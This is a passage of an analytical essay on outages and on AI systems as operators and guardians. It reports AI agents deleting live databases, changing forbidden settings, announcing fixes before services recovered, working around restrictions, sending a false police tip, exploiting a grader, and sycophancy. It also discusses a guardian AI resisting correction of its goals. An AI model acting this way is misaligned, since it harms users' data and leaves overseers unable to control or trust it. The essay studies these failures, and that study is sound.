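| 12 November | Microsoft | A latent bug on gateway servers |
| 13 November | Workday, which provides business software | An unintended connection between its disaster recovery system and its live databases |
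| 13 November | FAA | Routers overloaded with data |
| 16 November | United Airlines | None |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in systems on its own premises |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |

Deutscher adds an outage of a classified network at the US National Security Agency on 17 November, also without a stated cause.

Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that officials had looked very closely at the outages and ruled out an attack, which many people had first suspected. The detailed accounts from Microsoft and the FAA support him, since each explains the failure without an attacker. For United and the National Security Agency, the public has only the assurances of officials and the organisations themselves.

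There is also no obvious sign that one outage caused another. Microsoft's users had regained normal service more than four hours before the FAA's network became unstable, and neither organisation has reported a link. Kerravala concluded that the outages were unrelated as far as anyone could tell, though he saw one similarity, which was that each organisation had lost something it depended on. That is true of nearly every outage, so it does not explain why these happened so close together.

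Clayton gave a more specific explanation, that companies were fixing security weaknesses "on much larger scale" than before. AI models have found thousands of these weaknesses within a few months, as Deutscher explains, so administrators have to install fixes more often and with less time to prepare them. This shared pressure would make many separate mistakes more likely. The argument is reasonable in general. Administrators face Gray's old dilemma about when to change a working system, but with much more reason to hurry.

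Hurried security patches are a poor explanation for the best-documented outages. Microsoft's change was a fix, but the company had released it in July, over several weeks, rather than in a rush that November. It is not publicly known whether the fix closed a security weakness. The FAA's outage came from replacing old telephone equipment. Workday's came from a connection to its own backup system, which is a risk of redundancy and not obviously of patching. Apple's internal update could have been a security fix, and so could whatever preceded the bug at JPMorgan, but neither company has said so. On the public evidence, hurried security patches may explain two or three of the six outages at most, and none for certain.

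Six outages in six days could be a coincidence. The Uptime Institute counted 122 publicly reported outages in 2025, or about two every six days. If outages occurred at random at that rate, a given six-day period would contain six or more about 1.7% of the time. A year has 61 such periods, so a cluster this large would occur about once a year.

The chance of such a cluster depends heavily on which outages count. If only 30 a year are as prominent as these six, a similar cluster would occur by chance roughly once in a thousand years. But United's outage, which lasted half an hour and affected fewer than 150 flights, would probably have attracted little attention in a quieter week. After the failures at Microsoft and the FAA, journalists were looking for more, which makes any cluster appear larger than it is.

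Chance could therefore explain the timing, though the general risk of outages may also have risen. If faster patching is making outages more common, the effect should last for months, not just one week in November. To measure it, researchers would need to count the security fixes companies install and the outages that occur within a few days of a fix, then compare that outage rate with the rate in similar periods with no recent installations.

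## AI systems as operators and as replicated services

Gray wanted systems that needed as little human intervention as possible. Scripts have since taken over much of the routine work, but people still diagnose unfamiliar faults and decide how to repair them. AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read logs, run commands and look at the results, could now do that too. An agent can search thousands of lines of logs in minutes and does not tire during a long outage. Whether it would remove the operator as a cause of outages depends on how often it makes mistakes.

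### How often agents repair a broken service

Researchers test repair agents by deliberately breaking a running system. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 such problems, including wrong settings, damaged discs and overloads that sustain themselves. Agents diagnosed 38% to 73% of the problems correctly and repaired 40% to 79%, depending on the agent and its underlying model. They did best on faults in the applications and much worse on faults in the layers underneath. When two faults occurred together, the agents tended to explain only part of what had gone wrong. Scores were lower on *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026), a diagnosis test launched in May, where the leading models all scored below 50%.

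*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and set a stricter standard for success. It used 20 tasks on an online shop, a business management program and a workplace chat service. The agent had one hour, and its repair counted only if the service then ran normally for three minutes under continuing traffic and the fix survived a restart or a repeat of whatever had triggered the fault. The agent also had to leave protected data and unrelated settings alone.

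The best result was 64.3%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Across all reasoning-time settings, Astra succeeded in an average of 59% of trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. None of the other eight models averaged more than 44%. With only 20 tasks and three attempts per setting, the gap between the top two could easily be due to chance.

Agents often found the fix but still failed the trial. They typically took their first correct step after 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials they carried out every step of the reference solution, but 672 of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent announced that it had finished before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog was still blocking it. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by changing a setting again after getting it right. Agents that left the system alone after the full fix passed 70% of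 the time, compared with 53% for those that made further changes. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the average score only from 39% to 44%, while the cost of a trial more than doubled.

Human operators make these mistakes too, and *Incident-Arena* compared AI agents only with each other. Fu and colleagues cite another test, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. But DBA-Bench covers only one kind of work, and figures for AI agents go out of date within months.

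An agent that fails about a third of the time could still shorten outages. Suppose a person takes 90 minutes to repair a fault, while an agent repairs 64% of faults in ten minutes and delays the human repair by 30 minutes each time it fails. The average outage then lasts about 50 minutes. But if one failed attempt in ten also destroys data that takes another 24 hours to restore, the average rises to about 101 minutes, longer than the 90 minutes without an agent. The value of a repair agent therefore depends heavily on how much damage it does when it fails. In nearly a quarter of the failures in *Incident-Arena*, the agent had changed a setting it was not allowed to change.

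### When an agent makes the harmful change

Agents have already done this kind of damage outside tests. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but a rollback worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

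In December 2025, Amazon customers lost access for 13 hours to a tool for analysing their cloud costs, the Financial Times reported in February 2026. According to its sources, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate a software environment. Amazon blamed user error, not AI. It said that an engineer had broader permissions than intended, that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that the event affected one service in one region. Amazon nevertheless began requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

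Both explanations can be true, because the excessive permissions and the agent's choice would both count as root causes under the definition Google's network engineers used. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage. But broad permissions are more dangerous when given to an agent than to an ordinary script, because a script deletes an environment only if someone has written that step into it, while an agent can come up with the step itself.

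AI can also contribute to an outage by giving an engineer wrong advice, without operating the system itself. Amazon examined a run of outages on its shopping site in March 2026 and said that AI tools had played a part in only one of them, in which an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal page. An engineer who read the page directly might have noticed how old it was, or might have made the same mistake.

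Nobody has published a reliable count of such cases. Companies that sell AI tools have an incentive to blame the user, and journalists to put AI in the headline. Clark and colleagues cite a report that AI-generated code contains 1.7 times as many defects as code written by people. If that is right, and a team also makes twice as many changes with AI's help, it introduces 3.4 times as many defects unless its testing improves.

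Having an AI system enter commands instead of a person does not reduce the number of changes, and the security weaknesses that AI finds also need fixes. Deutscher quotes Prince Kohli, who has a commercial interest because he runs a software testing company, as saying that companies often release such fixes without fully understanding how they will affect connected systems.

### Agents that work around a restriction

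Unlike fail-fast components, AI agents often carry on when they should stop. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

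A month earlier, Anthropic had assessed incidents in which Claude took offensive action during cybersecurity exercises. The models kept trying to solve the exercise, although in some cases they tried to stop. Researchers then edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was not simulated. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely. Anthropic thought such attacks were unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October findings suggest that the tendency to persist with a task extends beyond such exercises.

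Persistence helps an agent work around a missing file but does harm when the obstacle is a safeguard. The agent often has to guess which it has met, and it frequently guesses wrong. Fu and colleagues cite a study by Ji and others in which coding agents given vague instructions for work on running systems went beyond what they were permitted to do in 56% to 68% of runs.

Tandem's processors monitored each other, so none had to detect its own fault. The equivalent for an agent is a limit it cannot change, such as permissions set by another system or a separate program that halts it. Such limits can also be flawed. During the development of *Incident-Arena*, one agent used a flaw in the test environment to run its own commands on the machine that graded it.

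Making agents stop more readily also leaves more outages for people to repair, perhaps in the middle of the night. This is acceptable if someone is on call and knows immediately when an agent has stopped.

### OpenAI: an update that flattered its users

AI models also run as replicated services. A company loads the same trained model onto many servers, and each copy usually receives the same system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation. If one server fails, another handles its requests, but a change to the model or its prompt can alter every copy.

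OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. Its responses were aimed at pleasing users, even when this was bad for them. They praised users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to favor answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

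OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, though fewer will have used this version in the few days it was live. By Sunday the company could see from feedback and internal measurements that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

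The update did well in automated evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the other results were positive.

The trial with a small group was in effect a staged rollout. It failed because one of the measurements in such trials was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update used as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on that measure. The change and the test therefore shared a weakness, much as two copies of a program share a bug. A larger or longer trial would not have helped unless OpenAI had measured something else.

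The programmer Simon Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. In Gray's terms, ChatGPT was available but unreliable. It responded throughout, so its availability figures would look normal.

### xAI: two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. The replies stopped within a day. xAI then published Grok's prompts and promised further checks on changes to them and a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

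Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to the code that fed instructions to the bot. The update had activated old instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it gave extremist replies to extremist posts. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI removed them, and Grok stopped posting text replies for a time. The safeguards promised in May had not stopped the update, perhaps because they focused on the prompt rather than the code that assembled it.

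xAI stressed that the underlying model had not changed in July. A system prompt is a form of configuration, and these incidents resemble the outages at Google and Cloudflare in which a new setting reached every server at once. All of the account's replies drew on the same instructions, so a fault could reach anyone on X who asked it a question. xAI did not say how many people saw the harmful replies. They were public, though, which probably helped outsiders to notice the problem quickly. Flattery in a private conversation is much harder to spot.

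### Anthropic: three bugs at once

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, records that the company had identified the causes by 12 September and closed the incident five days later. Its post-mortem describes three overlapping bugs, none of them in the trained models:

| What went wrong | Began | Effect | Reach | Reversed |
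|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Poorer answers | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing from 4 September |
| A wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Some requests to three models | Rollback on 2 September |
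| New code for choosing the next word exposed a bug in a compiler for the same chips | 25 August | The model sometimes missed the most likely word | Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to two other models | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault stayed small until 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one request sent to the wrong server. The share of users affected was higher than the share of requests affected because each user made many requests.

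Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, and releases changes to a small group of servers first. These checks missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still give a correct final answer. This form of fault tolerance hid the fault, as spare components often do. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.

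InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) emphasizes how hard it is to run one service on three hardware platforms. The variety kept the two bugs involving TPU chips from affecting requests that ran on other hardware. But it also caused users to see different symptoms at different rates, so their reports looked inconsistent. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by giving them a weaker model. The company denied this, and Willison quotes its statement that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

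Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another month of complaints, in spring 2026, to three changes in the products built around the model. The changes did not affect customers who used Claude directly through its API. Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April.

People took far longer to confirm faults that made AI answers worse than to notice a crash. When Google's Service Control failed in June 2025, staff were investigating within two minutes. OpenAI took about two days after its rollout to confirm a fault, and Anthropic's routing fault lasted a month before the correction began. A simple program can count the error messages from a crash, but to detect a worse answer, someone has to know what a good one would have looked like, and answers vary even when nothing is wrong.

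### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model from another company could check the first one's answers, or several models could vote on each answer. This is N-version programming with models in place of programs, and it helps only to the extent that the models make mistakes on different questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. Across 349 models and about 12,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. In another collection, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known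 connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy, because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

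Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models were more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A model used as a supervisor may therefore overlook mistakes that it would make itself.

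Models can make the same errors without having copied each other or learned from the same data. Some questions are hard, as Eckhardt and Lee pointed out about programs, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the answer key is wrong, two models that answer correctly will appear to make the same mistake. That could exaggerate the trend among the most accurate models, which make few real errors. Goel and colleagues found that difficult questions explained little of their result. They could not establish what did explain it, and their evidence came only from multiple-choice tests.

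*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) deals more directly with tempting wrong answers. Tieman and Markou asked 38 models ten sets of questions, five times each. For every pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same wrong answer. Pairs still failed together more often than these estimates predicted.

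Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that fail separately. They compared the models' replies to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts by compressing them, because two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs of models whose replies differed most by this measure had about half as much excess shared error as the most similar pairs. However, the relationship is weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning. They did not test whether choosing models this way makes a group more reliable.

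Voting among models works less well when they make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among equally good models might have done better, because in this one weak models could outvote the strongest.

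*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from different models, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem permitted. The problems came from programming contests and the models were mostly small or at least a year old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

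Changing the programming language did not help much either. Ron and colleagues tested AI-written programs and found 146 pairs written in different languages in which both programs sometimes failed. In 81 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

One can also express shared error as a number of independent opinions. If *n* estimates are equally good and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent estimates:

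effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured *r* for small models estimating quantities. Answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were equivalent to only 1.1 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.591, so 30 models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.7. Removing questions with suspect answer keys changed the average errors by only about 5%, so wrong keys were not the main reason for the correlation. *Hidden Clones* (2026) used a different calculation for 17 models that answer questions about images and found that they were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

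Language models also seem to make similar errors in forecasting, though the evidence is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 30% chance will have identical errors whatever happens, so part of the correlation may reflect agreement on reasonable odds rather than a shared mistake.

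All these tests use questions with checkable answers. They are poor evidence on whether two companies' models would become sycophantic at the same time, since that depends on each company's changes to training and instructions. OpenAI's April update would probably not have changed the behaviour of a second company's model, even if that model shared many of GPT-4o's factual errors.

Models from different companies can still make similar errors, so one may not be a useful check on another. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared models from Google's Gemma family and Alibaba's Qwen family as judges of factual claims. The Gemma judge's errors overlapped more with the larger Qwen judge's errors than the two Qwen judges' errors overlapped with each other. A second stage improved accuracy by ten percentage points where its errors overlapped least with the original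 judge's, and by three points where they overlapped most. The experiment covered only six arrangements of models, but the results suggest that it is worth measuring the overlap on the actual task before relying on one model to catch another's mistakes.

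## What the record implies for a guardian AI run as many copies

A guardian AI is a long-lived system that would protect humanity from catastrophe. The usual argument for building one is that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that governments will be too slow to stop them. A guardian would have to outlast many generations of hardware, so its designers would probably run it as many copies, as companies already do with AI models.

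The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made one of the more detailed proposals in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He described a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. Its fixed goals would include blocking any technology that threatened its work, avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also be strongly inhibited from changing those goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.

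Goertzel wanted the AI Nanny to give people 200 years, a number he admitted was arbitrary, to work out how to create far more powerful AI safely. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would hold back such AI forever.

Ben Goertzel thought a Nanny AI would be much easier to build than a "Friendly AI", which would keep its good intentions while making itself vastly more intelligent. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe Nanny AI requires solutions to most, if not all, of the same problems. If they are right, designers could easily get the goals wrong from the start, and every copy would then have the same wrong goals.

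### The case that copies could last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals for extremely long periods. In their definition, a feature of the world is locked in once the uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen sharply. The philosopher William MacAskill restated their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose a single dominant power wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It could take four steps:

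1. Train an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give that AI the power to do so, for example through military and police robots that obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that training produced, in several places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the AIs doing the work have kept their goals as they learned.

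MacAskill compared the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and their successors think differently. This scheme would remove that source of change.

Error correction can keep stored data intact for a very long time. If each bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, about 97% of bits stored only once would flip at least once over a billion years. At that rate, if a system stores every bit three times and resets all three copies to the majority value once a day, a petabyte of data (8 million billion bits) would still pick up almost 900,000 wrong bits in a billion years. With five copies of each bit, the chance of any wrong bit in the petabyte is about one in 34,000.

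The same method works for whole data centres. If each of five sites has a one in 1,000 chance of losing its data on any day, and the others restore it within a day, the chance of losing all five at once in a billion years is about one in 2,700.

A fixed number of copies still can't last for ever, because any constant risk adds up. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out how fast the number has to grow. Let *μ* be the chance that a copy fails in one period and *N*(*t*) the number of copies in period *t*. If the copies fail independently and surviving ones replace the lost ones quickly, the chance of getting through period *t* is:

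1 − *μ*^*N*(*t*)

The chance of surviving forever is the product of these terms over all periods. It stays above zero if the number of copies grows fast enough with the logarithm of time. For example, a system could start with two copies, each with a 1% chance of failing in a year, and add one copy at 10 years, another at 100 years, and so on. After a billion years it would have only 11 copies, and the chance that all of its copies ever fail in the same year is about one in 1,000.

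### The floor under the risk

Sandberg and Armstrong called independence "a very hard problem" in practice. They expected that risks affecting all the copies at once would be much larger than the risk of many separate accidents. A standard engineering model shows how much difference this makes. Let *p* be the chance that one copy fails in a period, and let *b* be the fraction of that chance that comes from causes shared by all the copies. Then:

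chance that all *n* copies fail ≈ *b* × *p* + ((1 − *b*) × *p*)ⁿ

More copies shrink the second term and leave the first one alone. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing in a year and a tenth of that comes from shared causes:

| Copies | All fail, no shared causes | All fail, a tenth from shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 10 | One in 10²⁰ | 0.00100 |

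The second copy makes the system about nine times safer. The third removes about 7% of the remaining risk, and all further copies together remove almost none of what is left. No number of copies can make the system more than 1 / *b* times as safe as a single copy, or ten times here.

Even when shared causes account for a very small fraction of failures, they account for most of the risk that all the parts fail together. The engineering course notes *Common Cause Failures* (2005) give a similar example with ten parts that each have a 1% chance of failing. Adding a shared cause with a 0.01% chance raises the probability of losing all ten from one in 10²⁰ to one in 10,000.

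A yearly risk of 0.001 adds up to an 18% chance of failure over Goertzel's 200 years and a 63% chance over 1,000 years. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of lasting a million years, a guardian would need a shared failure rate of about one in 100 million per year.

Nobody could establish such a rate by testing. It would take 300 million years of flawless operation, by the rule of thumb for trials without a failure. Running a million copies at once would not shorten the test, because they count as one trial for a shared fault.

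Correlation between only some of the copies does much less harm. In one of Sandberg and Armstrong's examples, a fraction *r* of *M* copies always fail together and the rest fail independently. The group is then as safe as 1 + (1 − *r*) × *M* independent copies. If 99 out of 100 copies always fail together and each copy has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all 100 fail is one in 10,000, a tenth of the floor in the table. One copy that shares no cause of failure with the others therefore adds more protection than any number of identical ones, but it is hard to know that a copy really is that separate.

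The model also assumes that one working copy is enough and that a failed copy simply stops. A guardian with robots could instead fail by doing something terrible. With three copies and the same figures, the risk depends on how the copies share control:

| Arrangement of three copies | Chance of disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| Failed copies stop, and any one working copy is enough | 0.10% |
| The majority decides, and a wrong majority is a disaster | 0.12% |
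| Each copy can act alone, and one wrong copy is a disaster | 2.8% |

In the last arrangement, three copies are nearly three times as dangerous as one. Redundancy reduces the risk of harmful action only if the copies can veto each other.

### A mistake to avoid with Tandem's figures

The outage records do not supply a value for *p*, so they do not support an estimate such as one joint software failure in about 430 years. That figure comes from applying the model to two systems that each have Tandem's 50 years between software outages, or a 2% chance per year, with a shared fraction of a tenth.

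That calculation largely counts the same redundancy twice. Gray's 50 years counted only the outages that users noticed after process pairs had masked most software faults. If the pairs survived about three-quarters of faults, as Lee and Iyer later estimated, the underlying faults occurred about once in 12 years per system. In that case, the 50-year figure is close to the rate at which faults got past both copies. A second complete system would help only with faults that the two systems did not share, and if both ran Tandem's software, they would share many.

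In this rough comparison, about a quarter of the faults got past the backup, well above the tenth assumed earlier. Neither number is an estimate for a guardian AI, because nobody knows how often one would fail or why.

### Which parts of a guardian its copies would share

The causes of computer outages all have counterparts in a guardian:

| Cause of outages | Counterpart in a guardian | How one fault could reach every copy |
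|---|---|---|
| Software | Trained values and reasoning | All copies use the same weights |
| Operators | Anyone who may instruct or retrain it | One instruction or training run applies to all |
| Configuration | Its goals, and its thresholds for acting | All copies read the same settings |
| Takeover code | The system that checks and replaces copies | It deletes good copies or restores bad ones |
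| Power and buildings | Its data centres and energy supply | One war or disaster destroys several sites |

Of the things the copies share, trained values are probably the most worrying. *Common Cause Failures* separates the loss of a supporting service, such as electrical power, from flaws built into every part, such as a bad design or, among people, incorrect training. A mistaken value learned in training would be a built-in flaw. The paper rates a power loss as easy to anticipate and guard against. It gives built-in flaws its lowest rating on both counts and adds that they usually have no warning signs.

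A wrong threshold could do as much damage, even though thresholds look more harmless. Suppose a guardian shuts down any laboratory that it judges to have more than a 1% chance of making a weapon, and someone enters 0.01% by mistake. All copies would begin closing harmless laboratories at once. A vote among them would not help, because they would all be using the same wrong threshold.

The outage record suggests that people can alter an AI's goals through ordinary changes to the system, even if the AI has no tendency to change them itself. Grok's behaviour changed because someone edited its instructions, and ChatGPT began flattering users because OpenAI added a reward signal that seemed useful. Goertzel asked what forces could make a Nanny selfish or greedy, since an AI built to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to change them. That is a fair reply to people who assume that power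 corrupts machines as it does humans, but it doesn't address changes that people make.

The repair system adds its own risk. Sandberg and Armstrong mention errors in detecting a lost copy or in finding a good one to replace it. They suggest running several independent repair systems, with a higher-level system to replace any that fail, and adding further levels in a slowly growing tree. They concede that faults in implementing this could still affect everything. Amazon's three Enactors, for example, did not protect DynamoDB from a race between two of them.

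Reloading the original AI as a check would detect a working copy whose goals had drifted, but it has a similar weakness. If the original had misunderstood the constitution from the beginning, it would approve every copy that misunderstood it in the same way. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic update failed for much the same reason.

*Survival Strategies* (2008) distinguishes two ways to survive indefinitely, by being many or by being smart. Natural selection works through numbers, while a single individual or civilisation has to rely on intelligence. A guardian with a thousand identical copies could survive the hardware failure of some of them. But if all the copies judge every situation alike, they would all make the same mistakes, so the guardian would have to rely on being smart, just as a single individual does.

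### Who would notice, and who could repair it?

Every outage in the record ended because someone outside the failed system noticed and repaired it. Users complained, monitoring programs raised alarms, and engineers restored an older version. Tandem's 11 years between failures was a good result partly because the customer was usually working again within hours.

A guardian that stopped working might also do little harm, if people could restart it. Suppose it is down for one day every ten years, and a threat that needs an immediate response arises once a century. If the two are unrelated, they coincide about once every 365,000 years. They may be linked, though, because an attacker could cause an outage or wait for one. A crisis would also put the heaviest load on the system, and outages tend to happen under heavy load.

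A wrong judgement is a much harder problem, because it may look like normal operation. Anthropic took a month to begin correcting a fault that gave some users worse answers, even though those users could compare Claude with what they were used to. If a guardian blocked a line of research because it judged that the work would lead to a plague, nobody would ever see whether it had been right. Engineers need this kind of feedback to find bugs, and a guardian's most important decisions would produce very little of it.

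Even if people did notice, they might be unable to act. Goertzel himself pointed out that a system that resists changes to its goals will also resist people who are correcting a mistake in them. He proposed giving the Nanny another goal, to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals, but he admitted that it might misunderstand that goal too. Repairing the system would then depend on the part that needs repair, much as Cloudflare's login page depended on the product that had failed.

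An external off switch would avoid this dependence, but whoever holds it would be an operator in the sense of the outage studies, and operators make mistakes. Attackers would also want to control it. Requiring several people in different countries to agree would reduce both risks but slow the response.

Goertzel's reply to all such worries was that a Nanny need not be perfectly safe, only better than the alternatives. That is the right comparison, but it requires an estimate of how likely the guardian is to go wrong. The previous sections don't provide one, though they suggest that the number of copies should have very little effect on that estimate.

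### Reasons a guardian might do better

Under commercial pressure, the companies in the outage record added features, ran mixed equipment and accepted some downtime that would have cost too much to avoid. A guardian's designers might make very different choices, four of which could reduce the shared failure rate.

**Checking its own code.** A guardian could try to prove mathematically that its programs meet their specification. Such proofs suit the repair system and the voting rules very well. They cannot show that the specification is right, and nobody can read trained weights line by line like a program. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill assumes that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, will advance before two countries can verify that each other's AIs would respect a treaty.

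About two-thirds of the large failures in Google's study of its networks happened during planned work, so a system that seldom changed would avoid many such failures. New data could still trigger faults in its existing code. Google's faulty quota code lay unused for two weeks until new data reached it, and a guardian would keep receiving new data about the world even if nobody changed its software.

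Different teams could train several guardians by different methods. If this cut the fraction of failures they share from a tenth to a hundredth, the yearly risk for three guardians would fall from about 0.001 to 0.0001. Evidence on separately written programs and on AI models suggests that some improvement is likely, but that difficult cases would still defeat several designs at once. All the designs would also need a common idea of what counts as protecting humanity, and an error in that idea would affect them all.

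If each team chose its own definition, the guardians might disagree about what to do. If two guardians each commanded robots and considered the other faulty, the result would be a far more dangerous version of the split brain in Google's network.

Nearly three-quarters of the confirmed software failures in Lee and Iyer's Tandem data were repeats of known faults, so a guardian that installed every fix could avoid many failures like the ones Tandem's customers had. But each fix would need a staged rollout, which would leave some copies exposed for longer. A guardian can also learn from a fault only if some copies survive it, so to keep learning it would need partial failures to keep occurring.

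### What freezing it would cost

If changes are dangerous, one could try to build the guardian well and then never change it. Goertzel noted that a Nanny with strong limits on modifying itself can't make itself dramatically more intelligent. He was willing to accept this drawback because it would last only 200 years.

Freezing the guardian would also preserve every mistake in it, including known faults. Tandem's customers could put off a fix until the next release, but a permanently frozen guardian would have no next release. Its moral mistakes would remain too. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new people who are free to think differently, and that designing the values of later generations could end that progress.

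The world would also keep changing. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Software can in principle run forever, he wrote, yet its values often change and it "consistently rots". Firms, cities and nations outlive their members, but their values change too.

The underlying hypothesis, from Robin Hanson's *Why Does Software Rot?*, is that systems that adapt to one set of conditions tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire offered Linux and the Apache web server as counterexamples, because programmers have patched both for decades and Linux has become far more flexible. Hanson replied that such systems last because their basic architecture still suits the problem, and that people usually have to start again when a new problem needs a different architecture.

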